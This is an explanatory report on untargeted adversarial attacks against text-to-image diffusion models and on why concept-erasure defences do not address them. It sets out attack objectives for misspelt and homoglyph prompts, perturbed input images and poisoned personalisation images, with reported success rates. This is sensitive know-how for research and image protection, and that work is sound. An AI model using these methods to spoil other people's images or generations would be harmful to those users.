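# Defending diffusion models against untargeted attacks that degrade quality, content or style

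## What is an untargeted attack on a diffusion model?

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. Most people encounter one as a text-to-image tool, which turns a typed description, called the prompt, into an image. The same kind of model can also edit a photograph, or learn a new face or painting style from a few examples. In all of these uses, a small change to the input can spoil the output. A misspelt word in the prompt may produce a picture of the wrong thing, and a photograph containing a pattern too faint to see may come out of an editing tool covered in a coarse texture. Researchers call such changes adversarial attacks. An attack is untargeted, roughly, when it makes the output worse or different in some general way without pushing it towards any particular subject.

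### The parts of a latent diffusion model

Most studies of these attacks use Stable Diffusion, an open-source image generator. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, reports that it had produced more than 12 billion images by then. Stable Diffusion's main parts are an image autoencoder, a text encoder and a denoiser.

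The denoiser does the central work, and its training rests on a simple recipe for adding noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, take a clean image $x_0$ and mix it with random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of the same size:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

In their experiments, the step number $t$ runs from 1 to 1,000, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0. At step 500, the image has a weight of about 0.28 and the noise about 0.96. By step 1,000, the image's weight is about 0.006, so the result is almost pure noise.

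The denoiser is a neural network, written $\epsilon_\theta$, that receives the noisy image and the step number and has to guess the noise. Its training loss is the average squared error of that guess:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\epsilon,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2\right]$$

During training, the program mixes random noise into a training image at a randomly chosen step, and the network predicts that noise. The training loss penalises the difference between the predicted and actual noise. To generate a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, each time removing part of the predicted noise. Many attacks on images find changes that make the training loss large.

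Running this process on full-size images takes a lot of computation. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) therefore moved it into a compressed space, called the latent space. An encoder $\mathcal{E}$ turns an image $x$ into a smaller array $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$, and a decoder turns such an array back into an image. Together they form the image autoencoder. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8, an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64. The compression drops fine detail that people can hardly perceive, so the denoiser can mainly model what the picture shows. The attacks on images described below still succeed, although one might expect the compression to drop a faint adversarial pattern too.

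The text encoder turns the prompt $y$ into a list of vectors, $\tau(y)$. These reach the denoiser through a mechanism called cross-attention: at several layers, each location in the latent grid compares itself with every vector from the prompt and takes in a weighted mixture of them, with more weight on the vectors that match it best. The denoiser now predicts noise with the prompt in view, and the loss becomes

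$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{E}(x),y,\epsilon,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y))\rVert^2\right]$$

where $z_t$ is the noisy version of the latent array. Rombach and colleagues trained the text encoder together with the denoiser. Stable Diffusion uses a ready-made one, CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to match images with captions. The denoiser never sees the words themselves. If a typo moves CLIP's vectors a long way, nothing further down the line can look back at the prompt and work out what the user probably meant.

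The last ingredient is guidance, which makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, blank out the condition (here, the prompt) at random during training, so that one network learns to predict noise both with it and without it. At generation time they combine the two predictions. In the notation that Zhang and colleagues use for Stable Diffusion, with $c = \tau(y)$ for the prompt's vectors, $\varnothing$ for an empty prompt and $s$ for the guidance scale,

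$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing)\big]$$

The term in brackets is the difference the prompt makes. Setting $s$ above 1 pushes the model further in that direction than the prompt alone would, which gives better individual pictures but less variety among them. Guidance also enlarges everything the prompt contributes, including the error from a bad prompt. If a change to the prompt shifts the prediction $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)$ by some amount, it shifts the guided prediction at that step by $s$ times as much, and a common setting is $s = 7.5$.

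### Perturbations and their budgets

A perturbation is a small deliberate change to an input, and its budget is the limit on how large the change may be. For images the usual limit applies to each colour value separately. The attacker replaces $x$ by $x + \delta$ and accepts the constraint

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \eta$$

which means that no single value in the image may move by more than $\eta$. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each one move by 8 levels, about 3% of the brightness range. A value of 120 can end up anywhere between 112 and 128. That is hard to see in any one pixel, but a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 such values, and the attacker gets to choose the change to every one of them.

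Papers state budgets on different pixel scales, so the same number can allow different amounts of change. In *Targeted Data Protection for Diffusion Model by Matching Training Trajectory*, Lee, Koo and colleagues (2025) perturb photographs to keep a model from learning the faces in them. They allow a change of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 12.75 levels out of 255. Ho and colleagues rescale pixel values to run from −1 to 1, and on that scale 0.05 would allow only about 6 levels. A change within the budget can still be noticeable. When Lee and colleagues raised the budget for three earlier methods, a kind of afterimage of a second picture became visible on top of the photograph.

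For text, the natural measure is edit distance, the smallest number of single characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one string into another. The edit distance between "red" and "read" is 1. Small changes to text are less likely to preserve meaning than small changes to pixels. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a 3% change in brightness, but changing one letter can turn "cat" into "bat", and a model that then draws a bat has made no mistake. Studies of prompts therefore allow only changes that leave the intended meaning clear to a human reader. *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks* (2023) uses typos, characters that look alike and spellings that sound alike. Its sample sentence about a red ball under a blue sky has "rde ball" and "blue skky" in the typo version, "rêd ball" in the look-alike version and "read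 ball" in the sound-alike version.

Some attacks on prompts are easier to notice. Zhang and colleagues classify prompt attacks by whether they change characters within a word, whole words, or whole sentences. They point out that an added nonsense word is easy to detect, so such an attack is better evidence of the model's fragility than of what an attacker could get past an attentive reader.

### Where a perturbation enters and what it does

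The simplest entry point for an attack is the prompt. Accidentally misspelling the key word can produce a picture of something else.

An attacker can also perturb the input image. Suppose a user uploads a holiday photograph and asks for a more dramatic sky. If the photograph has been perturbed, the encoder carries the effects of the perturbation into the latent space and the edit goes wrong, even though the prompt is fine and the photograph looks normal.

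Perturbations can also be in training images, typically those used for personalisation. DreamBooth, a widely used method, takes a few pictures of the user's dog, for example, and ties them to a rare made-up word, as in "a photo of sks dog". It does this by training the model further on those pictures with the loss given above, plus a second term that keeps the model from forgetting what other dogs look like. Because there are few pictures (Lee and colleagues used 12 per person), each has a lot of influence. Perturbed training images affect the fine-tuned model itself, so the effect can appear in everything the user later asks it to generate, whereas a perturbed prompt affects only one request.

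An "attack" on a diffusion model often involves no enemy. *ProTIP* (2024), a method for verifying the robustness of text-to-image models, also uses the term for random noise and honest human error. Artists and private people perturb their own pictures to spoil imitation by a model. Whether a perturbation is accidental or optimised still matters. The 2023 study of typos searches for the misspellings that do the most damage, so its results describe unlucky or hostile typos, and the average typo may well do less harm. *ProTIP* explicitly distinguishes earlier work, which measured the worst case, from its own estimate of how often random errors make a model fail.

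The effects fall into three rough groups, of which the most visible is loss of quality. In *Exploring Adversarial Attacks against Latent Diffusion Model* (2024), a version of an attack called AdvDM covered the output of two Stable Diffusion models with a lattice-like texture that made the pictures noisy and flat. Other attacks in the same comparison added noise or blur.

Content drift means that the picture no longer shows the content specified by the prompt or the source image. The same AdvDM perturbation had this effect on InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits images according to written instructions. A cake in the original became a head with candles burning above it. The same attack can therefore produce bad texture in one model and the wrong object in another, so whether it counts as a "quality" or "content" attack depends partly on the model attacked. Changes to the prompt can also cause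 drift. *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion* (2023) reports that adding five characters to a prompt was enough to move the pictures far away from the bicycle it described.

The remaining effect is a change of style. For example, a user asks for a watercolour of a harbour and gets the harbour, but it looks almost like a photograph. Style is harder to isolate than the other two. *Revealing Vulnerabilities in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Attacks* (2024) tries to force Stable Diffusion into chosen styles. Unperturbed prompts scored higher on semantic consistency than every attack did, which suggests that changing the style also disturbs the content. Stable Diffusion also sometimes produced the chosen style without any perturbation, so a single picture in the wrong style is weak evidence of tampering.

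### Targeted and untargeted

Researchers define targeted and untargeted attacks differently. Zhang and colleagues, who write about prompts, define a targeted attack as one that tries to get a malicious concept, such as nudity or violence, past a model's safeguards. An untargeted attack slightly changes a harmless prompt so that the resulting picture no longer has the same meaning as the original. They argue that untargeted attacks expose a lack of robustness, while targeted attacks expose a lack of safety.

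Lee and colleagues classify attacks more formally, by whether they have a specific target. Untargeted perturbations simply maximise the DreamBooth loss, so personalisation can fail in any way. Targeted perturbations minimise the loss for a chosen wrong output, such as another person's face. The target doesn't have to be malicious. The 2024 study of forced styles uses "targeted" in a similar sense, for any object or style that the attacker selects. In the bicycle study, the targeted version of the attack instead makes a chosen part of the prompt disappear from the picture.

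These definitions classify some important cases differently. Mist, a tool for protecting images against imitation, optimises its perturbation towards a fixed chaotic pattern. This makes it targeted by the formal test, since the optimisation has a definite goal. But Lee and colleagues observe that Mist uses this pattern only because it degrades the output more severely.

This report classifies attacks by the harm they cause, whatever goal the attacker gave the optimiser. An attack is targeted if its harm is tied to one concept, as when a banned subject or a particular stranger's face appears in the output. It is untargeted if the harm is general. Mist is untargeted by this definition, while an attack that turns every dog into a chosen breed of cat is targeted, even if the cat itself is harmless. Attacks that delete a chosen object fit neither category neatly, because their harm is tied to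 one concept but they add no unwanted content that a filter could catch.

This distinction matters in practice because, when the harm is a single concept, a defender can look for that concept in the output or try to remove it from the model, which is the idea behind concept erasure. There is no such concept to look for when an attack causes blur, adds a lattice texture or turns a bicycle into something unpredictable.

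### The gap that surveys identified in 2024

Truong, Dang and Le posed this as an open problem in the 2024 preprint of their survey, *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, which *ACM Computing Surveys* published in 2025. In the list of unsolved questions at the end of the preprint, they wrote that most existing work on adversarial defence relied on concept erasure, which can deal with pornographic or violent output. They said no one had investigated countermeasures against quality loss, "concept shifting" (called content drift here) or style transfer. They wrote that defence is difficult because these attacks have a general purpose and do not focus on any particular concept, so it is unclear what a defender should remove.

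The preprint's own list of 18 countermeasures to adversarial attacks supports them. Fifteen make a model unlearn a concept, and the other three search for prompts that produce banned content or try to screen out such prompts. Yet the preprint describes the main purpose of adversarial attacks on diffusion models as producing output that is low in quality or does not match the prompt. By that description, the defences available in 2024 were aimed at a special case of these attacks.

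"Not investigated" is a strong claim, and it depends on how much of the literature the survey covered. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a later and broader survey, criticises earlier surveys, including this one, for concentrating on classic attacks such as backdoors and membership inference (working out whether a given image was in the training data). Zhang and colleagues, who reviewed papers up to June 2024, offer some support for the claim. They found that several groups had worked on prompts that name many objects and attributes at once, but they described robustness to ungrammatical prompts with slight noise as "underexplored", a milder term.

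## How do these attacks spoil the output?

An attack on an image classifier aims to make it give the wrong label. The goal is less obvious for a diffusion model, because it gives no label and most prompts have countless acceptable pictures. An attacker therefore has to pick a measurable quantity, called the objective, that tends to go wrong when the picture does. *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* (2023), which attacks the parts of Stable Diffusion one at a time, mentions this difficulty and aims to distort whatever each part computes. Other studies use different objectives, which matters for defence because a model that resists one may still be vulnerable to another.

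### Changing the prompt

Changing one character of a word in the prompt can alter most of what CLIP's text encoder receives for that word. Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list, each with its own vector. A common word like "bicycle" normally has a token to itself, but a misspelt version breaks up into several fragments with unrelated vectors.

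*A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion* makes direct use of this sensitivity. The attacker adds five characters to a prompt $y$, choosing them so that the encoder's output for the new prompt $y'$ points in as different a direction as possible from its output for the old one:

$$\min_{y'}\ \cos\big(\tau(y),\,\tau(y')\big)$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The attacker needs a copy of the text encoder, which is public, but doesn't need to generate any images. An earlier attack needed 10,000 queries to the image generator for each prompt.

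The experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 20 prompts and ten pictures per prompt. It measured the CLIP score, the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the original prompt and the picture. Clean prompts scored 0.277 on average. The best of three search methods lowered this to 0.203. Five random characters lowered it only to 0.271, which suggests that the damage came from the search.

In the bicycle example mentioned earlier, adding a string beginning with "E" after "a black bicycle against a brick wall" produced robots. The researchers suspected a link to the film *WALL-E*, but the film explains little of the effect. Adding "E" or "WALLE", or writing "wall-E", left the score between 0.285 and 0.297, close to the clean prompt's 0.293, while the full string lowered it to 0.217. Screening prompts for suspicious words would therefore probably miss strings like this one.

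In *Stable Diffusion is Unstable*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) measured their attack's success on the generated picture itself. They used a CLIP-based classifier to sort each picture into one of 1,000 object classes, and changed the prompt to lower the intended class's score until another class scored higher. Because words are discrete, gradients can't be used to adjust them directly. Du and colleagues instead treated each word as a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary, used gradients to adjust the weights, and then sampled real words from the mixture. They kept the noun for the intended object in the prompt, and penalised changes that made the prompt read badly or moved it far from its original meaning.

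This attack succeeded for 91.1% of short prompts and 81.2% of long ones, while random changes to the words succeeded for 79.2% and 41.4%. Random words seem to do much more harm than random characters, probably because words have meaning. In one example, adding "and a ball" to "a photo of a bat" turned the animal into a baseball bat, which many people would also draw. Some of these successes are reasonable readings of a changed request, so the success rates overstate how often the model makes a mistake. When Du and colleagues dropped both penalties, success on long prompts rose to 91.3%, but the similarity between the old and new prompts fell from 0.84 to 0.37.

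Du and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion settles the outlines of some objects earlier than others. When a prompt names two objects, the one whose outline forms first can determine the shape and keep the other from appearing at all. Objects with similar outlines can also merge. For example, "a silver salmon and a feather" gave a feather in the shape of a salmon. To check this, the researchers started generating a salmon and switched the prompt to a feather early on, which produced a picture much like the merged one. Switching to "magician" produced nothing like a magician, presumably because the outlines have too little in common. Word order also mattered. In a long description of clogs, replacing "footwear" with "pistol" gave a pistol, but replacing "Dutch" with "pistol" still gave clogs.

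*Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks* stays closer to what the user meant, since it changes only spelling. Its attacker cannot see inside the model and can only submit prompts and look at the results. One picture is poor evidence here, because the model draws something different each time anyway. The objective therefore compares two whole distributions of pictures:

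$$\max_{y'}\ D\big(p(x\mid y')\,\Vert\,p(x\mid y)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(y,y')\le k$$

Here $p(x\mid y)$ is the distribution of pictures $x$ for prompt $y$, $D$ measures how far apart two distributions are, and $d$ measures how much the text has changed. In practice, the program generates a small batch of pictures for each version of the prompt. It finds the words that affect the pictures most, tries misspellings of them and keeps the most harmful ones.

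Attacks using typos or look-alike characters needed fewer than three single-character edits per prompt on average, and those using sound-alike spellings needed fewer than six. Three people judged how well the pictures matched the original prompts. By their judgement, the attack succeeded in about 70% to 86% of cases, depending on the prompts, the type of error and the measure of distance. These rates are slightly too high because they leave out cases where the misspelt prompt gave a clearly better match. Still, human judges are a useful check on the CLIP score, which comes from the same family of models as the encoder under attack.

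### One letter from another alphabet

Some look-alike letters can push the picture toward a particular culture. Unicode, the standard system for encoding text on computers, gives the Latin A, the Greek A and the Cyrillic A different codes, although they look identical. In *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2022), Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues replaced single Latin letters with such look-alikes, often in words that hardly matter to the picture. When the first letter of "A city in bright sunshine" was Greek, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 generated cities with traditional Greek architecture, and two of its four pictures looked like Athens. With the Scandinavian letter Å, it generated cities by the water. The effect was similar in Stable Diffusion 1.5, though sometimes less clear.

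The same letter can also have different effects in different models. An "o" with a dot below it occurs both in Vietnamese and in an alphabet for African languages. It made DALL-E 2's pictures look Vietnamese and Stable Diffusion's pictures look African.

Struppek and colleagues traced the effect to the text encoder. They took the difference between CLIP's vectors for Latin and Korean characters and added it to the vector for an English prompt. The pictures shifted towards Korean culture, although the prompt contained no Korean characters. In a statistical test on the vectors, they also found significant links between characters and cultures for all five scripts they tried. They found no significant links for any of these scripts in a version of CLIP trained on about a hundred languages. This last test covered only the vectors, so it suggests but doesn't prove that pictures made with a multilingual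 encoder would stay neutral.

This attack is close to the boundary between untargeted and targeted, because anyone who knows the alphabet can guess roughly how the image will change. But the change affects faces, clothes and buildings throughout the image, so a filter has no single object to detect. The edit distance is 1, and even a careful reader may not notice the edit.

### Changing an input image

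Images allow much finer adjustments than text. In projected gradient descent, the attacker computes how each colour value affects the objective, moves every value slightly in the harmful direction, cuts back any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats. Most of the attacks below use this method or a close variant, and differ mainly in the objective.

The simplest objective concerns only the encoder $\mathcal{E}$. The attacker pushes the latent code of the perturbed image as far as possible from the true code:

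$$\max_{\delta}\ \lVert \mathcal{E}(x+\delta)-\mathcal{E}(x)\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\eta$$

An editing program starts from this code, so even a perfect denoiser would edit the wrong thing.

AdvDM targets the denoiser. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Example Does Good*, designed it to stop people from using diffusion models to imitate an artist's paintings. It turns the ordinary training loss around, keeping the model fixed and changing the image to make the loss large. In the form that Xue and Chen (2024), in *Pixel is a Barrier*, give for latent diffusion models, the objective is

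$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)-\epsilon\rVert^2\right]$$

where $z_t$ is the noisy version of $\mathcal{E}(x+\delta)$. The attacker cannot compute the average over all steps and all possible noise, so each round uses a random sample. This also keeps the perturbation from depending on one particular draw of noise, which would be useless because the user's program will draw its own.

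AdvDM counts any error in the predicted noise as a success, whatever its direction. Another type of attack, which Truong and colleagues describe in their survey, shifts the mean of the predicted noise. The formula for a single denoising step shows why this could do more harm. Written for latent codes, it is

$$z_{t-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(z_t-\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\right)+\text{fresh random noise}$$

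where $\alpha_t$ is the factor for a single step and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of these factors up to step $t$. Any error in $\epsilon_\theta$ goes straight into the next latent code, multiplied by a known constant. Errors that point in different directions at different steps partly cancel out. A steady offset pushes the code the same way each time and can add up over dozens of steps.

Attacks can also work backwards from the finished picture. PhotoGuard, a 2023 method for protecting photographs from editing, includes one attack on the encoder and another on the whole diffusion process. In tests by Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), reported in *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection*, the diffusion attack took about 212 seconds per image on a graphics processor, compared with 8 seconds for the encoder attack.

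### Changing training images

Attacks on personalisation face an extra problem because the model's weights change as it trains on the perturbed pictures, and training is meant to reduce the same loss that the attacker raised. A perturbation that disrupts the original model may no longer work after a few hundred training steps.

Anti-DreamBooth, a protection method that Van Le and colleagues published in 2023, deals with this by posing the problem on two levels:

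$$\max_{\delta}\ L\big(\theta^*(\delta);\,x\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(\delta)=\arg\min_{\theta}\,L_{\text{DB}}(\theta;\,x+\delta)$$

At the inner level, on the right, a stranger fine-tunes the model on the perturbed pictures $x+\delta$, which gives the weights $\theta^*$ that minimise the DreamBooth loss $L_{\text{DB}}$. At the outer level, the owner of the pictures wants the model with these weights to do badly on the real pictures $x$. Solving this exactly would mean repeating the whole fine-tuning for every small change to $\delta$. Anti-DreamBooth approximates the solution by alternately training a stand-in model a little and adjusting the perturbation against that model's current state.

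Lee, Koo and colleagues argue that earlier methods base each adjustment to an image only on the model's current state, so later training dilutes the effect. Their method saves the weights at every iteration while a model learns another person's face. It then adjusts the protected photographs until training on them moves the weights along the same path. This steered the results towards the chosen face more reliably than the earlier methods, but the comparison used only the targeted versions of those methods. Forcing a model to learn a particular face is harder than stopping it from learning properly, so the comparison is weaker evidence of how quickly a purely destructive perturbation wears off.

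### Attacks that aim at a decoy

Many protective tools do not simply push an image away from its true latent code. They pull it towards the code of a chosen decoy:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert \mathcal{E}(x+\delta)-\mathcal{E}(x_{\text{decoy}})\rVert^2$$

Mist's decoy is the chaotic pattern described earlier. Gu (2024), in *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI*, notes that a well-chosen decoy also helps the perturbation survive attempts to remove it. Glaze, a tool for artists that Shan and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a style as its decoy. It changes a painting slightly so that its features resemble those of the same painting in another style. A model that trains on glazed charcoal portraits may learn something closer to abstract painting.

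Like Mist, Glaze causes a general failure for the person using the model. The owner of the images can choose a different decoy every time, so a defender cannot list the decoys and remove them from the model.

Universal perturbations provide more direct evidence for this. The attacks above compute a new perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the owner can add to any image, because the optimisation averages over many images:

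$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[L_{\text{inject}}(x+\delta)+L_{\text{suppress}}(x+\delta)\right]$$

Lee, Choi and colleagues trained such a pattern on 10,000 captioned images, using Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a budget of 10/255. Both terms of the training loss act on the cross-attention layers, which combine the prompt with the image. The first makes the layers' output for the perturbed image resemble their output for a decoy, such as a tiger. The second pushes that output away from the output for the original image. Protecting another picture then only requires adding the pattern to it, which doesn't need a graphics processor. A version trained on random jigsaw patterns and one generated picture of the decoy, without real photographs, was only somewhat weaker.

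They then compared each edited picture with its source by the similarity of their CLIP vectors. The average was 0.744 without a perturbation, and between 0.673 and 0.681 with five different decoys (the footballer Ronaldo, a tiger, a sunflower, a peacock and a mandala). If the decoy itself caused most of the damage, a footballer and a mandala would probably give more different results. The decoy does sometimes show through, as when an edit of a bus produced a human figure. But the method worked whenever the edit lost the original content, even if the result didn't look like the decoy.

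### Which component is the weakest?

Researchers mostly attribute the damage from prompt attacks to the text encoder. The query-free study reached this conclusion in 2023, and *CAHS-Attack* (2025) reached it again with a search that adds characters to the end of short and long prompts. Attacks that use only the encoder succeed, which shows that disrupting the encoder is enough to spoil the output, but other parts of the model may also be vulnerable.

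Two older experiments suggest that the denoiser has weaknesses separate from the text encoder's. When Du and colleagues studied how one object displaces another, they encoded "mountain" and "peafowl" in separate prompts and then joined the vectors. The mountain almost disappeared from the picture, even though the encoder never processed the two words together. In the 2023 study of typos, one attack objective was designed to keep the encoder's vectors close to the originals while driving the pictures away from the prompt. For a given change in the text vectors, the pictures deteriorated more than when the attack concentrated on the encoder. This evidence is weaker than the mountain result because the paper's numbers do not quite agree. In one case it gives slopes of 0.21 and 0.46, but it puts the largest difference at 0.15.

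Xue and Chen compared attacks on latent diffusion models with attacks on models that remove noise directly from pixels and have no encoder. They measured the edited images with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images. A higher FID means the edited images are further from the reference set.

| Model | Works on | Clean | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
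|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | latent codes | 45 | 113 | 179 | 226 |
| DiT | latent codes | 131 | 167 | 186 | 220 |
| Guided Diffusion | pixels | 109 | 109 | 110 | 110 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage 1 | pixels | 186 | 187 | 188 | 188 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage 2 | pixels | 85 | 87 | 82 | 86 |

Even at the largest budget, the attacks hardly affected the models that work on pixels. Xue and Chen explain that the encoder in latent diffusion models amplifies the perturbation, citing earlier measurements in which the latent code changed by up to ten times as much as the pixels. A pixel-space model doesn't amplify the perturbation in this way, and the perturbation arrives mixed with random noise, which the denoiser has learned to handle.

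FID alone is a poor guide to the robustness of DeepFloyd IF, because the model's first stage already had a worse FID on clean images than Stable Diffusion had under attack at 8/255. However, a separate measure of structural similarity also hardly changed under attack. A bigger worry is that someone may find a better attack objective, even though Xue and Chen adapted the loss to pixels and also tried attacking the whole process from end to end. Later researchers have designed perturbations specifically to withstand cleaning by diffusion models.

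The component-by-component study from 2023 seems to show the opposite. It compared edits of clean and perturbed images using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and lower when the attack disrupts the edit more. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, attacking the encoder gave 0.226, no more disruptive than random noise at 0.198. Attacking the denoiser's ResNet blocks, its convolutional layers, gave 0.076. By this measure, the denoiser is the weak point and the encoder is fairly robust.

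The two results conflict less than they appear to. An attack on the ResNet blocks still passes its perturbation through the encoder, which can amplify it, and uses the denoiser to find the most harmful direction. Xue and Chen removed the encoder, whereas *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* kept it and changed only the objective. The ranking in the 2023 study also depended on the model. On InstructPix2Pix, the encoder was the better target by this measure (0.125, against 0.153 for the denoiser), although attacking the denoiser moved the pictures further from the prompt.

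It is harder to explain why the encoder attack did no better than random noise on Stable Diffusion 1.5 in the older study. In the 2026 comparison, PhotoGuard's encoder attack disrupted edits by the same model about as much as its much slower attack on the whole diffusion process (0.386 against 0.382 in structural similarity). The older study allowed 15 rounds of optimisation and the newer one 100, which may account for part of the difference. Because of this, a weak result from an encoder attack is poor evidence that the encoder is robust.

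### Which attacks carry over to other models?

An owner who perturbs a photograph usually doesn't know which model a stranger will use to edit it. Lee, Choi and colleagues therefore computed perturbations on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and also tested them on other models. The table gives the similarity between the source and the edited picture, so a lower number means the edit lost more of the original content.

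| Editing model | No perturbation | PhotoGuard, encoder attack (16/255) | PhotoGuard, diffusion attack (16/255) | Universal pattern (10/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.744 | 0.677 | 0.662 | 0.673 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.743 | 0.663 | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.694 | 0.606 | 0.628 | 0.616 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 0.810 | 0.774 | 0.788 | 0.729 |

All three attacks transferred to the two other versions of Stable Diffusion with little or no loss of strength. On InstructPix2Pix, PhotoGuard's two attacks lost much of their effect, while the universal pattern kept more of its effect despite its smaller budget. The universal pattern also worked on real photographs, where it lowered the similarity for InstructPix2Pix from 0.803 to 0.706. But InstructPix2Pix was built from a version of Stable Diffusion, so the test shows transfer only between closely related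 models.

Newer models often use a transformer as the denoiser, whereas early versions of Stable Diffusion used a convolutional network. Xue and Chen's comparison above includes DiT, an early diffusion transformer, whose edits got clearly worse under attack. Changing the denoiser's architecture therefore does not remove the weakness by itself, at least while the model still works on latent codes. However, that experiment attacked DiT directly, so it did not test whether a perturbation made for Stable Diffusion would work on DiT.

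Attacks on prompts have transferred more widely between models. In 2023, Du and colleagues found that prompts optimised against Stable Diffusion also affected DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, and the study of typos showed examples of its attack working on DALL-E 2. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) tested SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion with two CLIP text encoders, one much larger than the original. The attacker changed at most two characters and lowered the average similarity across both encoders. For two of the first five captions in a standard dataset, SDXL drew completely different pictures. Five captions are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that adding a second, larger CLIP encoder is not enough to stop these attacks.

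Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, two later families of diffusion transformers, have new image autoencoders and use T5, a text encoder trained only on text, alongside CLIP. A misspelling that misleads CLIP may affect T5 less, and a pattern tuned to the old autoencoder may lose its effect on a new one. Only tests on the newer models can show how effective either attack remains.

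## Why does removing a concept not stop these attacks?

Concept erasure changes a model so that it no longer generates one named subject or style. For example, a painter may want a public model to stop imitating her work, and a company may want to release a model that cannot draw nudity. When the code is public, anyone can switch off filters on the output, so researchers looked for ways to change the model's weights instead. Most of the defences that Truong and colleagues listed in 2024 erase concepts. Because these defences remove only a named subject or style, there is little reason to expect them to stop untargeted attacks.

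### How erasure works

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) introduces Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which uses guidance in reverse. Ordinary guidance pushes each noise prediction in the direction that the prompt shifts it. ESD trains the denoiser to move its prediction in the opposite direction when the prompt names the banned concept. This training needs only the concept's name, such as "Van Gogh", and no images.

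Training uses two copies of the denoiser. One keeps the original weights $\theta$, and the other has weights $\theta'$ that change. In each round, the program partly denoises some random noise with the changing copy, using the banned name as the prompt, which gives a half-finished latent picture $z_t$. The frozen copy then predicts the noise in $z_t$ twice, once with the vectors $c$ for the banned name and once with the empty prompt $\varnothing$. The program combines the two predictions into a target,

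$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) - \gamma\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

and adjusts $\theta'$ to bring the changing copy's prediction for the banned name closer to it:

$$L_{\text{ESD}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_{\text{target}}\rVert^2\right]$$

The target is given by the guidance formula with a negative scale, $s=-\gamma$. At $\gamma=1$, it is as far from the unprompted prediction as the original "Van Gogh" prediction was, but in the opposite direction. The experiments used 1,000 of these rounds.

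How broadly ESD removes a concept depends on which layers it trains. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt comes in, so it mostly affects prompts that name the concept. ESD-u trains the other layers and removes the concept more broadly. This suits nudity, because many prompts that produce nudity never mention it. It is a drawback for styles, because using ESD-u to remove Van Gogh's style also removed aspects of it from other artists' styles.

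*Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023) trains the model to replace a banned concept with a broader "anchor" chosen by the user, such as "cat" for the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat. ChatGPT wrote 200 prompts about cats, the original model made 1,000 pictures from them, and the researchers replaced "cat" with "Grumpy Cat" in each prompt. Training then brings the model's noise prediction for the "Grumpy Cat" prompt close to the prediction for the "cat" prompt. This takes about five minutes per concept.

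Some methods need no training at all. Each cross-attention layer begins by multiplying the prompt's vectors by fixed matrices. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, compute a new matrix $W'$ from the old matrix $W$ by solving

$$\min_{W'}\ \sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert W'c_i - Wc_i^{*}\rVert^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert W'c_j - Wc_j\rVert^2$$

Here $E$ is the list of concepts to edit and $P$ is the list to preserve. Each $c_i^{*}$ is a replacement for $c_i$, such as "art" for an artist's name or the empty prompt for nudity. The problem has an exact solution, so the edit takes less than a minute. The method is called UCE.

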